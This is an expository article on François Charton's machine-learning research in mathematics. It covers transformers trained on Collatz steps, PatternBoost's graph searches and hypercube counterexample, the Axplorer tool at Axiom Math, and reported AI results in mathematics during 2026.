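GCD problems have a fairly small set of likely answers, so Charton turned to the Collatz sequence for a harder test, working with Ashvni Narayanan, a mathematician at the University of Sydney. The idea came from the 2024 programme that Charton helped to organise at Harvard. He began the work at Meta and had moved to Axiom Math by the time their paper came out in November 2025.

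The sequence starts from any positive whole number n. If n is odd, the next number is (3n + 1)/2, and if n is even, it is n/2. The Collatz conjecture, which dates from 1937, is that every sequence eventually reaches 1. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, did not try to prove it. They trained transformers to predict what they call a long Collatz step, which starts from an odd number, applies the odd rule until the result is even, and then halves it until the result is odd again. From 11, the calculation is

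11 → 17 → 26 → 13

The odd rule applies twice and the halving once, so the long step takes 11 to 13. If k is the number of times the odd rule applies and k′ the number of halvings, the answer is

((3/2)^k × (n + 1) − 1) / 2^k′

For n = 11, k = 2 and k′ = 1. A programmer would write the calculation as two loops, each repeating an operation until a condition is met. The calculation is difficult because k and k′ change with n.

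Charton and Narayanan trained 56 models, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million examples with starting numbers up to a trillion. The models for bases 24 and 32 gave the exact answer 99.7% of the time. Accuracy was 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3. Most even bases scored above 88%, while many odd bases finished near 56%, 71% or 82%. The scores clustered because every model learned the same classes of numbers in the same order, but some learned more of them than others. The numbers in each class share the same ending in binary (base 2).

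| Binary endings learned | Loop lengths (k, k′) | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 001 | (1, 1) | 25% |
| 1011 | (2, 1) | 37.5% |
| 1101 and 00111 | (1, 2) and (3, 1) | 56% |
| 00101, 10011 and 101111 | (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) | 72% |

In binary, 11 is 1011, so it belongs to the second class, which the base-3 model never learned. The number of 1s at the end gives k. The ending also determines k′, which is much less obvious, and Charton and Narayanan proved this after seeing the pattern in the models. Longer loops are rarer, and the models learned them later.

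The errors followed rules too. The base-27 model had learned to halve up to three times when k = 1. The number 53 needs four halvings:

53 → 80 → 40 → 20 → 10 → 5

For numbers of this kind, the model's answer was twice the correct one, as though it had stopped one halving too soon. Here that would be 10 instead of 5. A quarter of its answers were even, although every answer in its training data was odd. If k itself was too large, the models usually answered as though k were the largest value they had learned, with a single halving. Charton and Narayanan say in their abstract that such rules explain more than 90% of errors, and later in the paper they put the average at 97%. Charton calls the errors "shockingly nonrandom" in the slides for a talk, *Mathematical Discovery*.

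Charton and Narayanan infer that the models had little trouble with the arithmetic and failed because they misjudged how long the loops should be. This is well supported, since a model that had learned a pair of loop lengths was right on nearly all numbers that needed it. But the models had learned a list of special cases, not the procedure itself. Even the base-24 model failed whenever k was 11 or more, which happens for about one odd number in a thousand. A program of a few lines handles loops of any length. It is also unclear how the odd-base models recognised binary endings. When the two researchers trained models only to convert numbers from one base to another, 8 out of 108 reached 98% accuracy, all where one base was a multiple of the other.

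They also conclude that their models "never hallucinate random solutions", unlike LLMs. They attribute this to training on true statements, whereas an LLM learns which text is plausible, and plausible text can be false. The claim depends on a narrow meaning of hallucination, under which the models' errors don't count because they follow patterns. People also use the word for any wrong answer presented as if it were right, and these models presented all their wrong answers that way.

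### From small models to LLMs

The findings on generated data have the best support outside arithmetic, because Dohmatob and colleagues repeated those experiments on an LLM. They trained Meta's seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model to complete passages from Wikipedia, then trained new copies on its completions. The benefit of extra data tapered off much as it had for the GCD, and more sharply with each generation. Mixing in 2% of the original text greatly reduced the problem. The researchers adapted an existing LLM, so their results don't show what would happen if developers trained one from the start on generated text.

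Checking gave less consistent results. Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 summarise news articles and trained new copies on selected summaries. Llama 3 wrote better summaries, but training on the ones it selected worked about as well as training on a random selection. Training on Llama 2's own selections produced a better model than the original, although the eigenvalue model had gained nothing from selecting among its own answers. The researchers attribute this difference to what was being selected. The eigenvalue model could select only among answers to the same problem, while Llama 2's selections also determined which articles were used for training.

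Evidence from language models suggests, by contrast, that repeated data is no better than fresh data. Charton and Kempe cite work by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that up to four passes over the same text were about as good as fresh text and that further passes helped less and less. Danny Hernandez and colleagues found that repeating part of the data was harmful. Charton and Kempe object that web text already contains many uncontrolled copies, so these studies could not isolate the effect of repetition. They suggest repeating examples when adapting an LLM to a particular use, where the data contains fewer duplicates, but they did not test this.

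Some findings do not even carry over from one arithmetic problem to another. Making rare cases more common in the training data greatly improved the GCD models. When Charton and Narayanan made long loops more common, accuracy in odd bases fell almost to zero, and few even-base models improved much. The best training distribution for an LLM is therefore hard to predict from either experiment.

Their findings about loops and hallucination are also untested on LLMs. Their models had to produce the final number directly, while an LLM can write out each step of a calculation or write a program to do it. An LLM that works through 53, 80, 40, 20, 10 and 5 does not need to calculate the number of halvings in advance. A closer comparison would make an LLM answer without showing any steps and test whether its wrong answers were also off by powers of two.

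## PatternBoost, the move to Axiom and his view of language models

The experiments on generated data showed that a model can improve by training on its own answers if a program filters them first. In November 2024, Charton and three mathematicians, Jordan Ellenberg, Adam Wagner and Geordie Williamson, released PatternBoost, a method that uses this cycle to search for new mathematical constructions. These are explicit objects, such as graphs, that meet a condition or disprove a conjecture. PatternBoost needs no solved problems to train on, so mathematicians can try it on open questions.

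### How PatternBoost works

*PatternBoost* (Charton, Ellenberg and colleagues, 2024) introduces its method with a problem that mathematicians solved long ago. A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. The problem is to find the most edges a graph with 20 nodes can have without containing a triangle, meaning three nodes that are all joined to each other. The maximum is 100, reached by splitting the nodes into two groups of ten and joining every node in one group to every node in the other.

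The user supplies a score, which measures how good a candidate is, and a local search, a classical algorithm that repairs or improves a candidate by small changes. Here the score is the number of edges, with a penalty for triangles. The local search deletes edges until no triangles remain, then adds random edges for as long as it can without creating a new one. The method runs in a loop:

1. **Generate.** The team ran the local search 40,000 times from an empty graph. The most common result was 66 edges, and the best two graphs had 99.
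2. **Keep the best.** The top quarter became the training set.
3. **Train.** The program writes each graph as a string of 190 zeros and ones, one for each pair of nodes, and groups common runs of digits into tokens. A small transformer learns to predict the next token.
4. **Sample.** The trained model wrote 100,000 new strings, of which only 37,000 had the right length to describe a graph.
5. **Repair.** The local search removed triangles from these graphs and added edges where it could. This time 46 of them reached 100 edges.
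6. **Repeat.** The best graphs became the next training set. After five more rounds, nearly all the graphs had the two-group design.

Charton's earlier models translated a problem into its solution, but this one takes no problem as input. It learns what good graphs have in common and generates more of them, much as an LLM continues a text. Local search changes a few edges at a time and rarely arrives at the two-group design. The transformer learns the design but makes small mistakes, which local search can correct. When the team left out local search, the best graph after fifty rounds had only 48 edges.

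### A counterexample in six dimensions

The method's best-known result concerns hypercubes, which extend the ordinary cube to more dimensions. A six-dimensional cube has 64 corners, and each can be labelled with six binary digits. An edge joins two corners if their labels differ in exactly one digit, which makes 192 edges. Opposite corners, such as 000000 and 111111, are six steps apart along the edges, and no two corners are further apart. The problem is to remove as many edges as possible while keeping every corner within six steps of every other.

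The standard design starts by choosing two opposite corners as the top and the bottom. Every other corner keeps an edge leading up and an edge leading down. Suppose one corner is a steps above the bottom and another is b steps above it. The route between them through the bottom takes a + b steps, and the route through the top takes 12 − a − b. The two lengths add up to 12, so one of them is at most six. In d dimensions, the most economical version of this design has

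2^d + C(d, ⌊d/2⌋) − 2

edges, where C(d, ⌊d/2⌋) is the number of ways to choose half of the d digits, rounding down if d is odd. For six dimensions, that is 64 + 20 − 2 = 82. In a conjecture that CERMICS dates to 1992, the mathematician Niall Graham proposed that no design could use fewer.

PatternBoost found a graph with 81 edges. The local search added random edges until every pair of corners was close enough, then removed edges for as long as that remained true. In the graph it found, some corners have edges that lead only up or only down, which never happens in the standard design. Anyone can check the result without the model by measuring the distances between the 2,016 pairs of corners. The conjecture covered every dimension, so this one counterexample disproved it. The smallest possible number of edges is still unknown in general, and in five dimensions the search found nothing better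 than the standard design.

### Where it did less well

On other problems the gains were smaller. One was to choose as many points of a 64 × 64 grid as possible so that no three form an isosceles triangle. About three months of standard searches had reached 108 points. Training a transformer on the best of those solutions led to 110 within days, although the trend from smaller grids suggests that 112 is possible. On a problem about matrices, a search program that the team wrote specially for the task did slightly better than PatternBoost after two weeks.

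PatternBoost performed worst on the four-cycle problem, which asks for the most edges a graph can have without containing a closed loop through four nodes. For 33 nodes, the answer was already known to be 96. Fifty million local searches alone found at most 89 edges, while PatternBoost reached 96 after 116.5 million searches. With 34 nodes it found 95 edges out of a possible 102, and with 40 nodes it found 117 out of 127.

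In slides for a June 2026 talk, Charton lists later successes by other teams, including new counterexamples to a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. He also says the method was slow, needed a good initial sample and failed on hard cases. For 33 nodes, his team trained more than 100 models for over three weeks, and only one succeeded.

### From Meta to Axiom

Charton returned to these weaknesses at Axiom Math, which Carina Hong founded in March 2025. Hong had studied mathematics and physics at MIT and left a joint law degree and doctorate at Stanford to run the company. Axiom aims to build an "AI mathematician" that proposes new problems, solves them and proves that its answers are correct. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025) reported that the company launched publicly that October at a valuation of $300 million. By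 March 2026 it had raised another $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026). By then, Axiom was also presenting its technology as a way to check software written by AI.

Many of Axiom's first employees came from FAIR, including Shubho Sengupta, the chief technology officer, and Alberto Alfarano, Charton's co-author on Lyapunov functions. VnExpress' *Who is Carina Hong, the 24-year-old Stanford dropout drawing Big Tech talent* also names Aram Markosyan, who had led safety and fairness research at Meta, and says Charton "solved a 100-year-old math problem". This presumably refers to the Lyapunov work, which did not solve the problem in general.

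The date of Charton's move is uncertain by a few months. *Transforming Calabi-Yau Constructions* (Yip, Arnal and colleagues, 2025), first released in July, still lists him at Meta. His Collatz paper with Narayanan listed him at Axiom in November. Ngo (2025) writes in *Building math AI startup* that Sengupta was the company's first hire, after it closed its first funding round in September. If so, Charton joined between September and November, but other accounts call Sengupta a co-founder, so he may have joined earlier.

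The most recent source for his title is a company post of 25 March 2026, which he signed as "Discovery Team Lead". His slides from June list both Axiom and École des Ponts as his affiliations, and a book chapter from the same month, *Generating Special Triangulations with Transformers*, also lists him at Axiom. The chapter describes a model that divides four-dimensional shapes into simple pieces. String theorists use these divisions to build candidate geometries for the universe's hidden dimensions. The model takes a shape as input and outputs a division of it, as in the translation method, then trains on its own valid outputs, as in the PatternBoost loop.

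### Axplorer

The March post announced Axplorer, a free, faster version of PatternBoost that can run on a laptop. Alfarano and Charton (2026) present it in their paper, *Axplorer*, as a tool for mathematicians with little experience of AI. They put all the code in one programming language and changed how the program writes graphs as tokens and samples new graphs.

PatternBoost represents a graph as a string of zeros and ones, with an entry for every pair of nodes. For 33 nodes that is 528 entries, of which at most 96 can be ones. Axplorer lists only the edges. A transformer compares every token in a sequence with the others, so shorter sequences save a lot of computation, and they also proved easier to learn. In a test with 30 nodes, where the best possible graph has 85 edges, the new encoding found an 85-edge graph after two million candidates, while the old one had reached only 81 edges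 after 15 million.

The change in sampling concerns the temperature, a number T that controls how closely the program follows the model's preferences. If the model gives token i a raw score q_i, the program picks it with probability

p_i = e^(q_i/T) / Σ_j e^(q_j/T)

If only two tokens are possible and their scores differ by 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 84% of the time at 0.6. A low temperature therefore produces better candidates but more duplicates. Alfarano and Charton found that Axplorer worked better when it started at a low temperature and raised it once duplicates began to appear, which reverses the usual advice in search problems to explore widely first and concentrate on the best region later. For graphs with 29 nodes, a fixed temperature of 0.6 led to the best solution in five rounds, while 0.9 never did.

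| Four-cycle problem | PatternBoost | Axplorer |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates needed for 33 nodes | 116.5 million | 2.6 million |
| Computing time for 33 nodes | over three weeks, 100 processors | 2.5 hours, one processor |
| Successful runs for 33 nodes | one in more than 100 | all |
| Matches the best solutions for every size up to | 30 nodes | 40 nodes |

The 33-node run cost about three dollars. The post describes the gain in efficiency as "nearly 100x", but the number of candidates fell by a factor of about 45. Computing time fell by much more, though that comparison includes all of PatternBoost's failed runs.

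Axplorer makes the search take less computation, but these results add nothing to what mathematicians know about the four-cycle problem. It recovered the best values for all sizes up to 40 nodes, which were already known. No formula gives the answer for every size. One theorem covers sizes of the form q² + q + 1, where q is a power of a prime, and gives 90 edges for 31 nodes (q = 5). For 33 nodes, the general upper bound is 101 edges, five more than the true maximum. On the two grid problems described in the post, Axplorer also matched earlier records or came close to them.

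The local search is still essential because, even late in training, most of the graphs that the model generates contain four-cycles. The discoveries come from the local search, which uses these graphs as starting points. Charton's slides describe another failure, which he calls diversity collapse and for which he knows of "no obvious solution". After many rounds, the training set can fill up with copies of a single graph that differ only in the order of their nodes, and learning stops.

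Axplorer also has competitors that did not exist when the team began PatternBoost. One is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which an LLM writes programs that build mathematical objects and the system keeps improving the best programs. Charton asks in the slides whether anyone should still use PatternBoost, given such tools. His three co-authors have already used AlphaEvolve. In October 2025 Ellenberg, who was studying a problem about permutations with Williamson and others, asked Wagner, by then at DeepMind, to run AlphaEvolve on it. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the resulting program led them to large hypercubes inside a structure that mathematicians had studied for fifty years.

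Williamson told the magazine that earlier machine-learning methods took "real engineering effort" and were extremely difficult for mathematicians without the right background. With LLMs he can run an experiment in 20 minutes that would have taken him two weeks two years earlier. Axplorer is meant to reduce the same difficulty, but its users must still program their own rules and local search. Williamson also has reservations about LLMs. He said that in his experiments "most of the time it doesn't work", and he sees some possibility that the craft mathematicians have dedicated their lives to will lose much of its value.

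### "A strong bias towards past research"

Charton was cautious about LLMs in the first half of 2026. In an MIT Technology Review article in March, he called them "conservative" and said that their early successes had come on neglected problems. Such problems may be open because few people have tried them rather than because they are hard. Terence Tao, a prominent mathematician who uses AI, made a similar point in Quanta Magazine in April, saying that the models were "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit".

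Charton states the same view more bluntly in his June slides. He describes discovery with LLMs as "literature search on steroids", with a few spectacular results on Erdős problems and "a lot of crowdsourced noise". He writes that LLMs have "a strong bias towards past research", and he still proposes small, single-problem models as the alternative because they have no past research to imitate. Neither the slides nor the Axplorer post covers AI safety or governance, and Charton is not known for public statements on either.

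Axiom Math's *Attacking Hard Open Problems* (November 2025) gives a longer version of the argument. The post is signed only "Mathematical Discovery Team", so the wording can't be attributed to Charton, although it describes his projects as the team's own. It argues that LLMs will not discover "the next Galois theory". In the nineteenth century, Évariste Galois explained why there is no general formula for equations of the fifth degree and above by studying the symmetries of their solutions, and his idea grew into a new branch of algebra. According to the post, LLMs learn to recombine what people have already written, which suits steady progress within a theory, but a new theory requires something unlike the training data.

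This is a plausible account of why LLMs might find new theories difficult, but the post includes no experiment to support it. The hypercubes inside the permutation structure are some evidence against it. No one had asked AlphaEvolve to look for them, and one of the mathematicians, Nicolás Libedinsky, said a human with the same train of thought would be "extremely creative". Still, it was the mathematicians who read the program and recognised what it had found.

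### What happened later in 2026

The explanation based on neglected problems soon stopped fitting the results. In May, AI produced a major result on Erdős's 1946 unit distance problem. Lausson (2026) reported in *L'IA d'OpenAI résout 10 problèmes mathématiques de haut niveau* that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten major open problems by August. Peyré (2026) reports in *Le Jour où… « L'IA a fait des maths mieux que moi »* that OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion in September and more than 700 manuscripts on other problems in October. He also reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's LLM, Claude.

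The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859, carried a million-dollar prize and was probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. According to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, the proof comes with 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The problem was not neglected, so Charton's remark no longer describes what LLMs can do, though it may still be accurate about the early successes.

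Axiom's other main project, AxiomProver, translates problems from ordinary language into Lean and develops proofs, which a separate program checks. By May 2026, five journals had accepted papers based on its proofs, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). In October the company used AI to translate the classification of finite simple groups into Lean. Axiom Math's *Notes from the frontier* calls it the longest proof in the history of mathematics. During this work, the company's engineers found counterexamples to a claim in one published argument, though other proofs of the same theorem remained valid.

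In his slides, Charton had attached the warning "caveat emptor" (buyer beware) to this kind of automatic translation, without giving his reasons. One known risk is that Lean can confirm a proof of the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. The October results show that translation now works on a very large scale, but someone still needs to read the definitions and the final statement.

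Most of the September and October summaries in Axiom Math's *Selected publications* credit AxiomProver, and none mentions PatternBoost or Axplorer. One paper concerns the Collatz conjecture, the subject of Charton's last study of arithmetic. Axiom used the prover to formalise and improve a recent theorem about how many starting numbers reach 1, and the prover found the improvement without human help.

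The claim about new theories is harder to judge, because a proof can settle a famous question without introducing an idea that anyone uses again. Peyré, an applied mathematician, accepts that AI can find proofs that would have escaped him, but he places much of the value of mathematics in noticing that one idea might explain two distant problems and gradually building a concept that others can use. In October, Axiom's mathematicians proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis for a large family of related functions, and AxiomProver checked the proof. The next day Manjul Bhargava, a Fields medallist, used the theorem to make progress on a different conjecture about primes, but he was applying it within an existing theory. To refute the discovery team's claim, an LLM would have to introduce a new concept that mathematicians then adopted for their own problems.
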